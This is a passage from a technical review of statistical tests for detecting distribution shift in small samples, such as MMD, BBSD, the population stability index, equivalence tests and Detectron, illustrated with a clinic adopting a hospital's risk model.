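Here φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ measures similarity between those features, and q measures similarity between the original inputs. The small positive number ε keeps the original inputs in the comparison, so the kernel can in principle detect any difference, even one the network's features miss. The kernel is trained to maximize the ratio J = MMD²/σ_J, where σ_J measures how much the MMD estimate varies from sample to sample. For reasonably large samples, a higher J nearly always means higher power. Liu and colleagues describe classifier tests as essentially a special case of this method.

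The analyst has to choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest, because a kernel chosen to separate two samples will separate them even when nothing has shifted. Testing on the same cases would produce far too many false alarms. But splitting a small sample leaves too few cases either to choose a good kernel or to test for a shift. A larger reference set doesn't solve this, because the new cases are still scarce.

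Liu and colleagues tested for a difference between CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to reproduce it. After training on 100 images from each set, a deep kernel detected the difference 10% of the time with 200 further images and 42% of the time with 900. Two classifier tests stayed at about 6%.

### "Failing Loudly" and later benchmarks

*Failing Loudly*, a benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues from the late 2010s, made BBSD a standard choice. They created shifts by altering the test sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added noise, removed images of one class, or rotated, moved and enlarged the images. They also made adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to mislead a network. For most shifts, they varied the strength or the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%). The test samples ranged from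 10 to 10,000 images, but the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because they require so much computation.

The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each of three methods detected. The MMD figures are for features from an autoencoder with random weights (an autoencoder is a network that compresses images), which was the best representation for MMD overall.

| Images in the test sample | BBSD with KS tests | MMD on autoencoder features | Domain classifier |
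|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 20 | 28% | 27% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 40% | 11% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 500 | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

The averages hide large differences between shifts. With 20 images, BBSD detected 54% of large shifts. Its detection rate first exceeded 50% at 500 images for medium shifts and at 10,000 for small ones. Lipton and colleagues designed BBSD for label shift, but when the shift was the removal of images from one class, which is a kind of label shift, BBSD detected it only 7% of the time with 50 images. Each result is an average over five random splits of the data, so small differences in the table mean little. The tests also found a shift already present in MNIST, where handwritten sixes lean slightly to the right in the official training set but not in the test set.

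Later benchmarks support some of these findings. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, found that KS tests on a classifier's outputs also worked well on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with a stronger network. They also scored each image by the network's confidence and compared average scores, but reported that such single-image methods can miss a shift in the population.

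BBSD has no clear advantage on tabular data, which is closer to the clinic's records. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tested ten types of shift on 21 tabular datasets, with samples of 10 to 2,000 cases. Averaged over all shifts, KS tests on the input features and the domain classifier were among the most accurate single methods. Combining BBSD with the feature tests, using thresholds measured on each dataset, was slightly more accurate. The best single method depended on the type of shift, which a clinic doesn't know in advance.

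The weakness of BBSD is clearer on medical images. In Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments, BBSD detected changes in disease frequency better than MMD did, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of women to men in chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD detected at least 80% except when the features came from a network with random weights. Koch and colleagues had earlier found MMD less accurate than BBSD on retinal photographs. The choice of features may explain part of the disagreement, because MMD's detection rates in Roschewitz and colleagues' study depended heavily on which network produced the features.

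How hard a shift is to detect also depends on the representation. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the *Failing Loudly* experiments using KS tests and MMD, and found that adversarial changes were the hardest type to detect when they affected few images. Rabanser and colleagues had called these changes easy to detect with BBSD. This is probably because an attack on a classifier is meant to change its outputs, which BBSD tests.

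### Borrowing kernels from related comparisons

If 50 patients are too few to train a kernel, the hospital might train one beforehand on similar problems, which Liu and colleagues call *meta two-sample testing*. Each practice problem is a pair of distributions with plenty of data. The hospital could create these pairs by comparing its own wards, scanners or years.

Meta-KL learns a starting point for a deep kernel, so that a few training steps on the new data are enough to adapt it. Meta-MKL trains a separate kernel on every practice task and uses the new data only to choose the weights for averaging these kernels. It learns one weight per task instead of all the parameters of a network, so it needs far fewer new cases.

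In the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, the practice tasks came from CIFAR-10's labelled training images. With 100 images from each set for adaptation and 200 for testing, Meta-MKL detected the difference 28% of the time and the ordinary deep kernel 10%. With 500 test images, the rates were 73% and 22%. The extra data explain only part of Meta-MKL's advantage, because an ordinary deep kernel trained on the same additional CIFAR-10 images, but without the tasks built from their labels, reached 33% with 500 test images.

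How much this helps depends on how similar the practice tasks are to the real one. Liu and colleagues measure this with a number γ, the largest difference in J between two tasks for any kernel under consideration. They prove that, with high probability, the J of the kernel chosen by Meta-MKL falls short of the best possible J by no more than

2(γ + ξₙ + ξₘ),

where γ compares the real task with any one practice task. The term ξₙ is the error from learning a kernel on that task's n cases, and ξₘ is the error from choosing the weights with m new cases. The bound is therefore small only if at least one practice task is close to the real one and has plenty of data. The last term shrinks roughly with the cube root of m, so halving it takes about eight times as many new cases.

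With few new cases, it may be better to use them all for testing than to adapt the kernel to them. In an artificial example with ten cases for choosing the weights and 200 for testing, Meta-MKL had a power of 79%. Giving every borrowed kernel the same weight and testing on all 210 cases gave a power of 78%, so almost all the benefit came from the practice tasks. A clinic could therefore take a kernel the hospital had already trained and use all 50 patients for the test, although the published experiments used larger samples.

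The permutation test keeps the false alarm rate correct even if the practice tasks are irrelevant, but power may then be low. Liu and colleagues warn that the method favours differences like those in the practice tasks. A kernel trained only on scanner changes may therefore be poor at detecting a new mix of patients.

### Tests that avoid splitting

Some recent tests still set aside data for training. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026), for example, learns its statistic on one part of the data and runs the permutation test on the rest. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) lists the main alternatives to splitting the data, including learning from additional data, combining kernels as MMD-FUSE does, and selective inference.

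Selective inference chooses a kernel using the same cases it tests, then corrects the p-value for that choice. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) introduced a version for MMD. When Liu and colleagues applied it to their borrowed kernels, its power was 6%, compared with 79% for splitting the data. This version has to use a much less accurate estimate of MMD, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of not splitting the data.

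A two-sample test can fail on small samples even if it has no trained component. In *High-dimensional two-sample testing*, Ghosh, Sherkar and colleagues (2026) examined a test that ranks cases by matching them to a fixed set of reference points. With 20 cases in each group and up to 2,048 measurements, its power stayed near 5% even when one group had twice the variance on every measurement. In high dimension, all possible matchings have almost the same total distance, so the ranks become nearly arbitrary. Their alternative assigns each case to another case in the combined sample so that the total distance is as small as possible. Few links between the two groups, such as hospital and clinic patients, then indicate a shift. They prove that this test becomes reliable as the number of measurements grows, provided the average difference per measurement doesn't shrink to zero.

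New tests do not always improve much on MMD. *A nonparametric two-sample test using a parametric integral probability metric* (2026) reports 46% power for its new test and 45% for MMD in one simulation with 512 measurements and 200 cases in total.

The design of Tian and colleagues' LOTTERY fits the clinic's situation most closely because it learns only from reference data. It divides the hospital's records into three parts and uses the first to learn several scores for how unusual a patient is. One score measures distance from the average patient, accounting for how measurements vary together. Others measure distance to the nearest hospital patients, local density of patients, or similarity to selected hospital patients.

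The test uses the second part of the hospital records to put all the scores on the same scale and set their weights. A score gets more weight if its average varies little between random groups of hospital patients but changes when the program slightly alters their data. The test then averages each score over the clinic's patients, squares these averages and takes their weighted sum. A permutation test then mixes the clinic's patients with those in the third part of the hospital records. All 50 clinic patients therefore count towards the test.

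On the artificial clusters, with 4,000 reference cases, LOTTERY detected the shift 52% of the time with 20 new cases and 82% with 50. The next best tests reached 12% and 23%. LOTTERY needed the large reference set. With 50 new cases and only 100 reference cases, it detected the shift 8% of the time, slightly less often than MMD-FUSE. The limit on what extra reference data can achieve still applies, but here those data also helped determine what to measure in the new cases.

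With 100 reference images, LOTTERY detected adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images 81% of the time from two new images and 97% of the time from four. However, the features came from the network under attack, and an attack that changes a network's output is likely to change those features strongly, while a different mix of patients may not change them as much. In tests with ten normally distributed measurements, 50 new cases and 4,000 reference cases, LOTTERY detected the shift 32% to 54% of the time, depending on the kind of shift.

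### What a representation discards

A representation makes a test stronger by removing variation unrelated to the shift, but it can also remove the shift, as in the earlier example of recording only whether patients are over 65. The chest X-ray results cast doubt on Rabanser and colleagues' speculation that such cases would be extremely rare unless someone created them deliberately. A pneumonia model's outputs may be almost the same for men and women, so BBSD would miss a large change in the ratio between them.

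Large pretrained networks provide richer features and need no training on the new cases. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks trained on images without diagnostic labels were particularly good at revealing subtle input changes. But even these features omit some information. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small local changes to images from three collections totaling about 493,000 chest X-rays, then tried to distinguish altered from unaltered images using the features of five large pretrained networks.

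The usual whole-image summary was almost useless for detecting the changes, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52. Features from only the altered region gave an AUROC close to 1, so the information was present in the networks but was lost when the regions were combined into one summary. A two-sample test on such summaries could therefore miss a small recurring scanner defect or an increase in tiny nodules. Testing the regions separately could detect such changes, but it would bring back the multiple-testing problem unless the clinic knew which region to test.

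Using two representations reduces the risk of missing a shift. Roschewitz and colleagues combined BBSD on the model's outputs with MMD on general image features, using a Bonferroni correction. The clinic could do the same with its risk figures and a few features chosen in advance. With the correction for two tests, the test on age needs about 57 patients instead of 48 to detect a rise from 40% to 60%.

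## How can the size of a shift be measured from few samples?

An analyst can estimate the size of a shift only roughly from fifty patients, and so should report a range rather than a single number. Most measures of size also come out above zero even when nothing has changed, so the analyst has to know what value to expect without a shift. An equivalence test can show that a shift is small, but it usually requires more patients than the clinic sees in a month.

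A p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the number of cases, so it does not measure size. If seven of the clinic's first ten patients are over 65, compared with 40% at the hospital, the p-value is 10%. If 4,200 of 10,000 patients are over 65, it is about 0.005%. The larger sample gives much stronger evidence of a shift, but the shift is only about two percentage points. The ten patients suggest a shift of 30 points, but the evidence for it is weak.

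### Four measures of distance

The *population stability index* (PSI) comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether borrowers still resemble the people on whom a credit model was built. The analyst sorts cases into B bins, such as age bands, and computes

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the share of reference cases in bin j and pⱼ is the share of new cases. If the share over 65 rises from 40% to 60%, two bins give 0.2 · ln(0.6/0.4) − 0.2 · ln(0.4/0.6), or 0.16. The index is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, which are 0.08 each in this example.

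Unlike the PSI and the KL divergence, the *Wasserstein distance* depends on how far apart the bins are. It is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the clinic's age distribution is the same as the hospital's but shifted up by five years, the Wasserstein distance is five years. A common variant averages the squared distances and takes the square root.

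The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the previous section can also serve as a distance, but its scale depends on the kernel. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easily a test on 50 cases tells them apart. The difference tends to be easier to detect when the cases within each group are very similar. For a kernel with a maximum of 1, they correct for this by dividing MMD² by 4 minus the sum of the two average similarities within the groups. In the earlier example, with averages of 0.6 and 0.7 within the groups and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.3 and the rescaled value is 0.3/2.7, or 0.11. If the averages were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, MMD² would still be 0.3, but the rescaled value would be 0.09.

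### Why estimates exceed zero without a shift

The obvious way to estimate the distance between two distributions is to use the observed samples in their place, which is called a *plug-in estimate*. Chance differences between the samples increase the estimate whatever their direction, so they don't cancel out.

Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, give an extreme example with one case from each of two identical distributions. The two values will almost never be equal, and the squared Wasserstein distance between the samples averages twice the variance, although the true distance is zero. More cases reduce this error, but if ages at the clinic and the hospital follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years, 50 clinic patients will still appear to differ from the hospital's population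 by about 2.7 years on average.

When each sample has many measurements, adding samples reduces the error in an estimated distance slowly. In d dimensions, for d of at least five, the error in the plug-in estimate of the squared Wasserstein distance shrinks at a rate of about n^(−2/d), where n is the number of samples. With ten laboratory values per patient, halving the error therefore takes about 32 times as many patients. Papp and Sherlock note that no estimator can improve on this rate without further assumptions about the distributions.

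The KL divergence is also hard to estimate when some categories are rare. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients have a diagnosis that affects one hospital patient in a million. That diagnosis alone contributes 0.1 · ln(100,000), or 1.15, to the divergence. If it affected one hospital patient in a billion, it would contribute 1.84. The hospital's 50,000 records would probably contain no such patient in either case, so they can't show which figure is right. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) proves that no estimator is reliable for all pairs of distributions unless the ratio between their probabilities has a known upper bound.

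### The stability index when nothing has changed

Suppose the clinic sorts 100 patients into ten age bands, each of which holds a tenth of the hospital's patients. If nothing has shifted and the reference set is very large, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) cites Kullback's *Information Theory and Statistics* for this result. That distribution has mean B − 1, so the index here averages about 9/100, or 0.09, and exceeds 0.1 about 35% of the time.

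Yet 0.1 is the customary warning level. Potgieter and colleagues trace it to E. M. Lewis's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994), where an index below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use these levels without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss shifts. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, also gives a fixed rule of thumb, describing any value above 0.2 as a significant change regardless of sample size.

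The table shows how the index behaves with ten equally common bins and no shift. The figures for 0.25 come from simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, and the rest come from the chi-squared approximation.

| Patients in the test sample | Average index | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Chance of reaching 0.25 | Level exceeded by 5% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 83% | 24% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.9% | 0.17 |
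| 200 | 0.045 | 2% | below 0.01% | 0.085 |
| 500 | 0.018 | almost zero | below 0.01% | 0.034 |

The approximation is somewhat optimistic for small samples. With 50 patients, it puts the chance of reaching 0.25 at 19% rather than 24%.

Potgieter and colleagues also object that fixed levels miss real shifts in large samples. With 500 cases and a true index of 0.1, the estimate reached 0.25 only three times in 10,000. This objection is less convincing, because an accurate estimate of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. Fixed levels are a bigger problem in small samples, since with 50 cases and the same shift, the estimate reached 0.25 in 55% of samples.

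A small reference set adds further noise. If the hospital released only m records, nm/(n + m) replaces n in the formula, so 100 records from each site double the average index to 0.18. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calculates that with five bins and two samples of equal size, ignoring this noise raises a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 31%.

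Empty bins are another difficulty. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that the index becomes infinite when a category appears in only one of the two populations. With ten equally common bins, this happens in about 5% of samples of 50 patients and in nearly all samples of ten. Potgieter and colleagues leave out the term for a bin with no new cases, but a group that has vanished from the clinic then adds nothing to the index. For the KL divergence, Bu and colleagues add a constant to every count in the distribution in the denominator. With ten bins and a constant of 1, an empty bin in a sample of 50 gets a share of 1/60 instead of zero. Ba recommends the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

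Using fewer bins is simpler and reduces noise. With two age groups and 50 patients, the index averages 0.02 when there is no shift and exceeds 0.08 in 5% of samples. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 40% to 60%, the true index with two bins is 0.16. With ten bins, the true index is the same if the mix of ages within each group doesn't change, but chance adds another 0.18 on average. However, using fewer bins hides changes within each group, as merging diagnosis codes does.

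### Bias correction and intervals

The simplest correction subtracts the measure's average value when there is no shift. If 30 of the clinic's 50 patients are over 65, the index with two bins is 0.16, and the corrected figure is 0.14. When there is no convenient formula for this average, the hospital can estimate it by drawing random groups of 50 from its own records.

Papp and Sherlock estimate the squared Wasserstein distance between two sites from samples of equal size. They take the squared distance between a new sample and a reference sample, then subtract the squared distance between two reference samples. On average, the estimate is exactly right if the sites are identical or differ only in their means. It is too high if the clinic's patients are, in a particular sense, more spread out than the reference patients, and too low if they are less spread out. They expect that users will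 rarely be able to verify how the spreads compare in this sense.

Subtracting a baseline removes the average error but not the variation between samples. With 50 patients, ten bins and no shift, the corrected stability index falls between about −0.13 and 0.20 in 95% of samples. Rounding negative values up to zero would bring back part of the bias, even though a distance cannot be negative.

A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. If 30 of 50 patients are over 65, the observed share is 60% and its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 46% to 74%. The share over 65 may therefore have risen from 40% by as little as 6 points or as much as 34. Over this interval, the stability index with two bins ranges from about 0.02 to 0.48, which covers all three of Lewis's categories.

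For more complicated measures, analysts often use the *bootstrap*. A program draws 50 patients at random, with replacement, from the clinic's 50 and recomputes the measure. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results serves as the interval. This can fail badly in small samples. Suppose 4% of the clinic's patients have a condition. There is a 13% chance that none of the first 50 has it. In that case no resample contains a patient with the condition, so the bootstrap interval for its frequency runs from zero to zero, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%.

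The bootstrap also adds resampling noise to the sampling noise already in a distance. With ten bins, 50 patients and no shift, the stability index averages 0.18 in the original samples but about 0.36 in the resamples. The middle 95% of the resampled values will almost never include the true value of zero.

Papp and Sherlock instead use the *jackknife*, which estimates the standard error by leaving out one case at a time. For their corrected squared distance, they use a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. They found no satisfactory normal approximation for the estimate of the unsquared distance, so they suggest using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but requires 4.5 standard errors either side.

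### Testing whether a shift is small

A clinic often wants to show that its patients are similar enough to the hospital's for the model to be used. An ordinary test can't show this, because it may miss a shift simply because it has too little power. In an *equivalence test*, the null hypothesis is instead that the shift is at least as large as a chosen margin. The clinic concludes that the shift is smaller only if the data give good evidence against that hypothesis.

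The simplest version consists of *two one-sided tests*. To show that the share over 65 is within 10 points of 40%, the clinic has to reject both the hypothesis that it is 30% or less and the hypothesis that it is 50% or more, each at the 5% level. This is roughly the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely between 30% and 50%. If the true share is still 40%, the number of patients needed for 80% power is

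n ≥ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 206.

At 50 patients a month, the clinic needs just over four months to show equivalence within 10 points. A margin of 5 points would take about 820 patients, or more than 16 months. After one month the clinic cannot show equivalence within 10 points whatever it observes, because even an observed share of exactly 40% has a 90% interval from 29% to 51%. With 50 patients, it has 80% power only for a margin of about 20 points.

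*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) extends the idea to whole records by using MMD. The true distance between two populations is at most the observed distance between the samples plus the distance of each sample from its own population. The last two distances are unknown, but resampling approximates how large they tend to be. The test adds the 95th percentile of their sum to the observed distance and declares equivalence only if the total is below the margin. In simulations, an alternative test based on a normal approximation declared equivalence too often when the true distance equalled a small margin. The resampling test controlled its error rate but had less power.

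Zhou and colleagues also use a margin, but their null hypothesis is that the shift is within it, so a rejection shows that the shift is too large. They suggest reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance", but Liu and Gandy consider tests of this form unsuitable for showing that a shift is absent. Liu and Gandy's caution is justified with 50 patients. A permutation test cannot calibrate either approach, because patients from the two sites are not interchangeable when the null hypothesis allows the sites to differ.

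The margin is the hardest choice. Zhou and colleagues propose basing it on the distance between two populations where the model is already known to work acceptably. The hospital could use two of its own sites. Liu and Gandy show how to find the smallest margin that a sample can confirm with a given power, but that margin depends on the number of patients rather than on how much change is safe. Potgieter and colleagues' recommended tolerance has a similar weakness, because they tie it to the standard error. In their examples, it is 4 percentage points per category with 50 cases and five categories, but only 0.15 points with 10,000 cases and 20 categories. A clinic that followed this rule would tolerate less change as it saw more patients, even if the risk to them stayed the same.

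### One scale for inputs and outcomes

The measures so far do not show whether the inputs, the outcomes or the link between them changed. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, put all of these changes on one scale with a method called DetectShift. It relies on the fact that the KL divergence between joint distributions splits in two ways:

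KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X) = KL(Y) + KL(X | Y).

The conditional terms are averages over the new population. In the earlier blood-marker example, only the complication rate differed, at 10% in the hospital and 4% in the clinic. Splitting the total divergence of 0.0253 into Y and X given Y assigns all of it to Y, which identifies the change as label shift. The other split assigns 0.0016 to X and 0.0237 to Y given X. Someone who saw only that split could mistake the change for concept shift. The inputs alone account for about 6% of the divergence.

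DetectShift estimates the divergence for X by training a classifier to distinguish hospital patients from clinic patients. The classifier's odds that a patient comes from the clinic, adjusted for sample sizes, estimate how much more common such patients are at the clinic than at the hospital. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over clinic patients held out of training gives the estimate of KL(X). Adding the outcome to the classifier's inputs gives an estimate of KL(X, Y), and subtraction gives the conditional terms. If the classifier learned nothing from a few dozen patients, it would assign every patient a ratio of 1, and the estimated shift would be zero.

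Only KL(X) can be estimated without outcomes from the clinic. The other four quantities need labels, which Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Even with labels for all 50 patients, the estimate of KL(Y) would be very uncertain. It would be 0.105 if no patients had a complication and 0.002 if four did. If the true complication rate were 4%, the probability of seeing no complications would be 13%, and the probability of seeing exactly four would be 9%.

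DetectShift also gives a p-value for each type of shift. For X, Y and the two together, it uses an ordinary permutation test. For X given Y, it shuffles patients between sites only among those with the same outcome, so if the clinic had only two complications, there would be little to compare in that group. For Y given X, it replaces the clinic's outcomes with random draws from a model of the outcome given the inputs. If that model is inaccurate, the false alarm rate can rise.

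Maia Polo and colleagues tested DetectShift on much larger samples than the clinic's. They first used Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, with 20,000 borrowers a month. The shift in the inputs grew throughout, and from February 2020 a larger share of the total shift came from changes in the rate of late payment and in its relation to the inputs. In another experiment, they gradually mixed a second collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, using about 3,100 images for each mixture. DetectShift detected a shift in the images but not in how the labels depended on them, and reweighting the training images to match the new ones improved the predictions.

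## Can the deployed model be used to detect shift?

The deployed model can help detect a shift from as few as ten new cases if its training data don't determine the correct predictions for those cases. The usual method trains a second model to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it on as many new cases as possible. With ten cases and a 5% false alarm rate, the best-known test of this kind had detection rates of 35% to 97% across three real shifts. It is much less suited to shifts that only change the proportions of familiar types of patients, and it cannot detect a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs unchanged.

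Suppose nearly every hospital patient with a raised kidney value is over 65. One model could base its higher risk predictions on the kidney value and another on age, and both would fit the hospital's 50,000 records about equally well. If the clinic sees many young patients with raised kidney values, the two models will give different predictions for them. At least one model must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the hospital's records. The *disagreement rate* is the share of cases on which a second model's prediction differs from the deployed model's.

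### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave this idea a mathematical form called *PQ learning*, where P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution in deployment. The learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. On all other inputs it abstains, which at the clinic would mean leaving the decision to a doctor. With high probability, the result must satisfy

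Pr_P(x is outside S) + Pr_Q(x is in S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε.

The first term is the share of hospital patients on whom the model would abstain, and the second is the share of clinic patients who would get a wrong prediction. The definition limits abstention at the hospital because no fixed limit would make sense at the clinic, where the model should abstain on all patients if they are all unlike the hospital's. The model's abstention rate at the clinic can exceed its rate at the hospital by at most the total variation distance between the two populations.

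Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier h on the labelled cases. It then searches for a classifier c that matches h on every training case but differs from it on as many new cases as possible, and it abstains wherever c and h differ. It repeats the search on the remaining new cases until no such classifier differs from h on more than a share ε of the new cases.

This provably limits errors if the true rule is one of the classifiers the algorithm can choose and holds at both sites without exceptions. The true rule then fits the training cases perfectly. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new cases, the true rule would disagree with it on those cases, so the search could not have ended.

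The guarantee requires far more data than a small clinic has. With 50,000 cases from each site and a linear classifier that uses nine measurements, it limits wrong predictions at the clinic to 27% and abstention at the hospital to 14%, at 95% confidence. With fewer than about 3,000 cases from each site, the limit on wrong predictions exceeds 100%. In the worst case, where an adversary picks the new cases, more data from the hospital can't make up for too little from the clinic. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any learner then needs at least on the order of d/ε² cases from each site, where d measures how flexible the classifiers are.

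Ginsberg and colleagues list several reasons why Rejectron is impractical. It handles only yes-or-no outcomes, it assumes a program that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors, and it has no safeguard against overfitting. It also repeats each of the n training cases n + 1 times, so that the penalty for contradicting h on one of them outweighs any possible gain on the new cases. With 50,000 hospital records, this repetition would produce a dataset of about 2.5 billion rows.

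### How Detectron works

Ginsberg and colleagues turned Rejectron into *Detectron*, a test for shift. It compares predicted classes, so the clinic would first have to choose a cut-off, for example by calling any patient with an estimated risk above 20% "high-risk".

Detectron trains a second model g of the same type as the deployed model f. On the hospital's training cases, g learns the true outcomes with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. On the new cases, it learns to avoid f's predictions. With N classes, the loss for a new case x is

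−[1 / (N − 1)] · Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log g_c(x),

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. This *disagreement cross-entropy* is lowest when g gives no probability to f's prediction and divides it equally among the other classes. With two classes, it is the ordinary loss with the label flipped. A simpler method would be to maximize the ordinary loss for f's prediction, but that loss has no upper limit, which makes training unstable.

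The total loss gives each training case a weight of 1 and each new case a weight of λ = 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of new cases. Ginsberg and colleagues justify this choice with a counting argument. With 50 new cases, λ is 1/51, so contradicting f on all 50 counts for 50/51, which is less than the 1 for getting a single training case right. So g should never get a training case wrong in order to disagree with f more often. This weighting has the same purpose as Rejectron's repeated rows but doesn't enlarge the dataset. The argument is only approximate, because cross-entropy depends on how confident a prediction is as well as whether it is right. Detectron therefore also checks g on held-out hospital cases and stops training if its performance falls more than five percentage points below f's.

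One extra model may not disagree with f on every new case where disagreement is possible. Detectron therefore trains up to five extra models in turn, each using only the new cases on which all earlier ones agreed with f. Its disagreement rate is the share of new cases on which at least one of these models disagrees with f.

That rate means little by itself, because a flexible model can learn to contradict f on some cases even when nothing has shifted. To calibrate the test, Detectron draws 100 random sets of held-out hospital patients, each as large as the test sample, and runs the whole procedure on each. The sizes must match because contradicting f on 50 cases is harder than on ten. The test reports a shift if the clinic's disagreement rate is above the 95th percentile of the 100 hospital rates. For example, if that percentile were 18 patients out of 50, the test would report a shift only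 if the model contradicted f on at least 19 of the clinic's patients.

A second version of Detectron uses *entropy*, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For each patient, it averages the probabilities from f and the extra models and computes the entropy of the average. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares these entropies with those from the hospital sets, and the threshold again comes from the calibration runs. Entropy reflects how strongly the models disagree as well as how often, so each patient can provide more information.

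### Training on every test case

The safest design would train g on half of the clinic's patients and measure disagreement on the other half. Ginsberg and colleagues prove a theorem for this design. If the two populations are the same, held-out cases from both sites are equally likely to produce disagreement, so with ten held-out cases from each site, the probability that the clinic has more disagreements than the hospital is at most 41%. If the true probability is higher, there must be a shift.

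However, splitting the 50 patients reduces the test's power, as it does with classifier tests. Suppose g disagrees with f on 10% of hospital patients and on 20% of the clinic's held-out patients. With 25 held-out patients, five disagreements give a p-value of 9.8% in a one-sided binomial test. With 50, there would be ten disagreements and a p-value of 2.5%.

Detectron instead trains on all the new cases and measures disagreement on those same cases. The theorem no longer applies, because g has learned to contradict f on exactly these patients. The false alarm rate now depends on the calibration. If nothing has shifted, the clinic's 50 patients are one more random set from the same population, so disagreement on them should exceed the threshold about 5% of the time. This argument does not guarantee power or show that an alarm means worse predictions.

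Calibration also needs enough held-out hospital patients. In the heart disease experiment described below, the original sites had about 600 patients in total, so the 100 calibration sets of 50 must have overlapped heavily. The threshold then depends partly on which patients happened to be held out.

### Power with 10, 20 and 50 cases

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three real shifts, all of which made predictions worse:

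- The UCI Heart Disease data contain nine features per patient. Models trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary made predictions for patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The AUROC of a model made of decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph node tissue. A network trained on images from three hospitals classified images from another, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 81%.
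- CIFAR-10.1 is the later reproduction of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.

The table shows power at the 5% significance level across 100 random test samples, with standard errors of up to five percentage points. "Best baseline" is the highest power among the seven comparison methods, which include BBSD.

| Data | Cases | BBSD | Best baseline | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
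|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease | 10 | 13% | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| | 20 | 22% | 51% | 57% | 88% |
| | 50 | 46% | 98% | 82% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 16% | 42% | 97% | 97% |
| | 20 | 38% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| | 50 | 87% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| | 20 | 5% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| | 50 | 12% | 74% | 83% | 92% |

On the two medical datasets, Detectron's advantage is greatest with ten cases. On the heart data, a classifier two-sample test matched it at about 40 patients. The 97% power on ten tissue images is consistent with the earlier limits on small samples because this shift is large, with visibly higher contrast in the new hospital's images.

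One comparison method was an ordinary ensemble, which trains several models from different random starting points without training them to disagree. On CIFAR-10.1, testing the ensemble's entropy worked almost as well as Detectron with 10 or 20 images, but detected only 68% of shifts with 50. On Camelyon17, it detected 14% of shifts with 10 images. Searching for disagreement therefore helped most where independently trained models made similar predictions.

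The heart disease comparison partly reflects a difference in models. Detectron and the classifier test used decision trees, while BBSD and the other methods used a small neural network whose AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.42. BBSD might have done better or worse with the trees' outputs. Unfortunately, this is the least even of the three comparisons, and its data are the most like the clinic's records.

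### D3M, which works without the training data

Calibrating Detectron can require training 500 extra models, five for each of 100 rounds. That is manageable for decision trees that train in less than five seconds, but it takes a lot of compute for large networks. The hospital can calibrate before the clinic opens, but it has to do so again for each sample size. The final test trains up to five more models and needs the hospital's training records, which the clinic may have no right to see.

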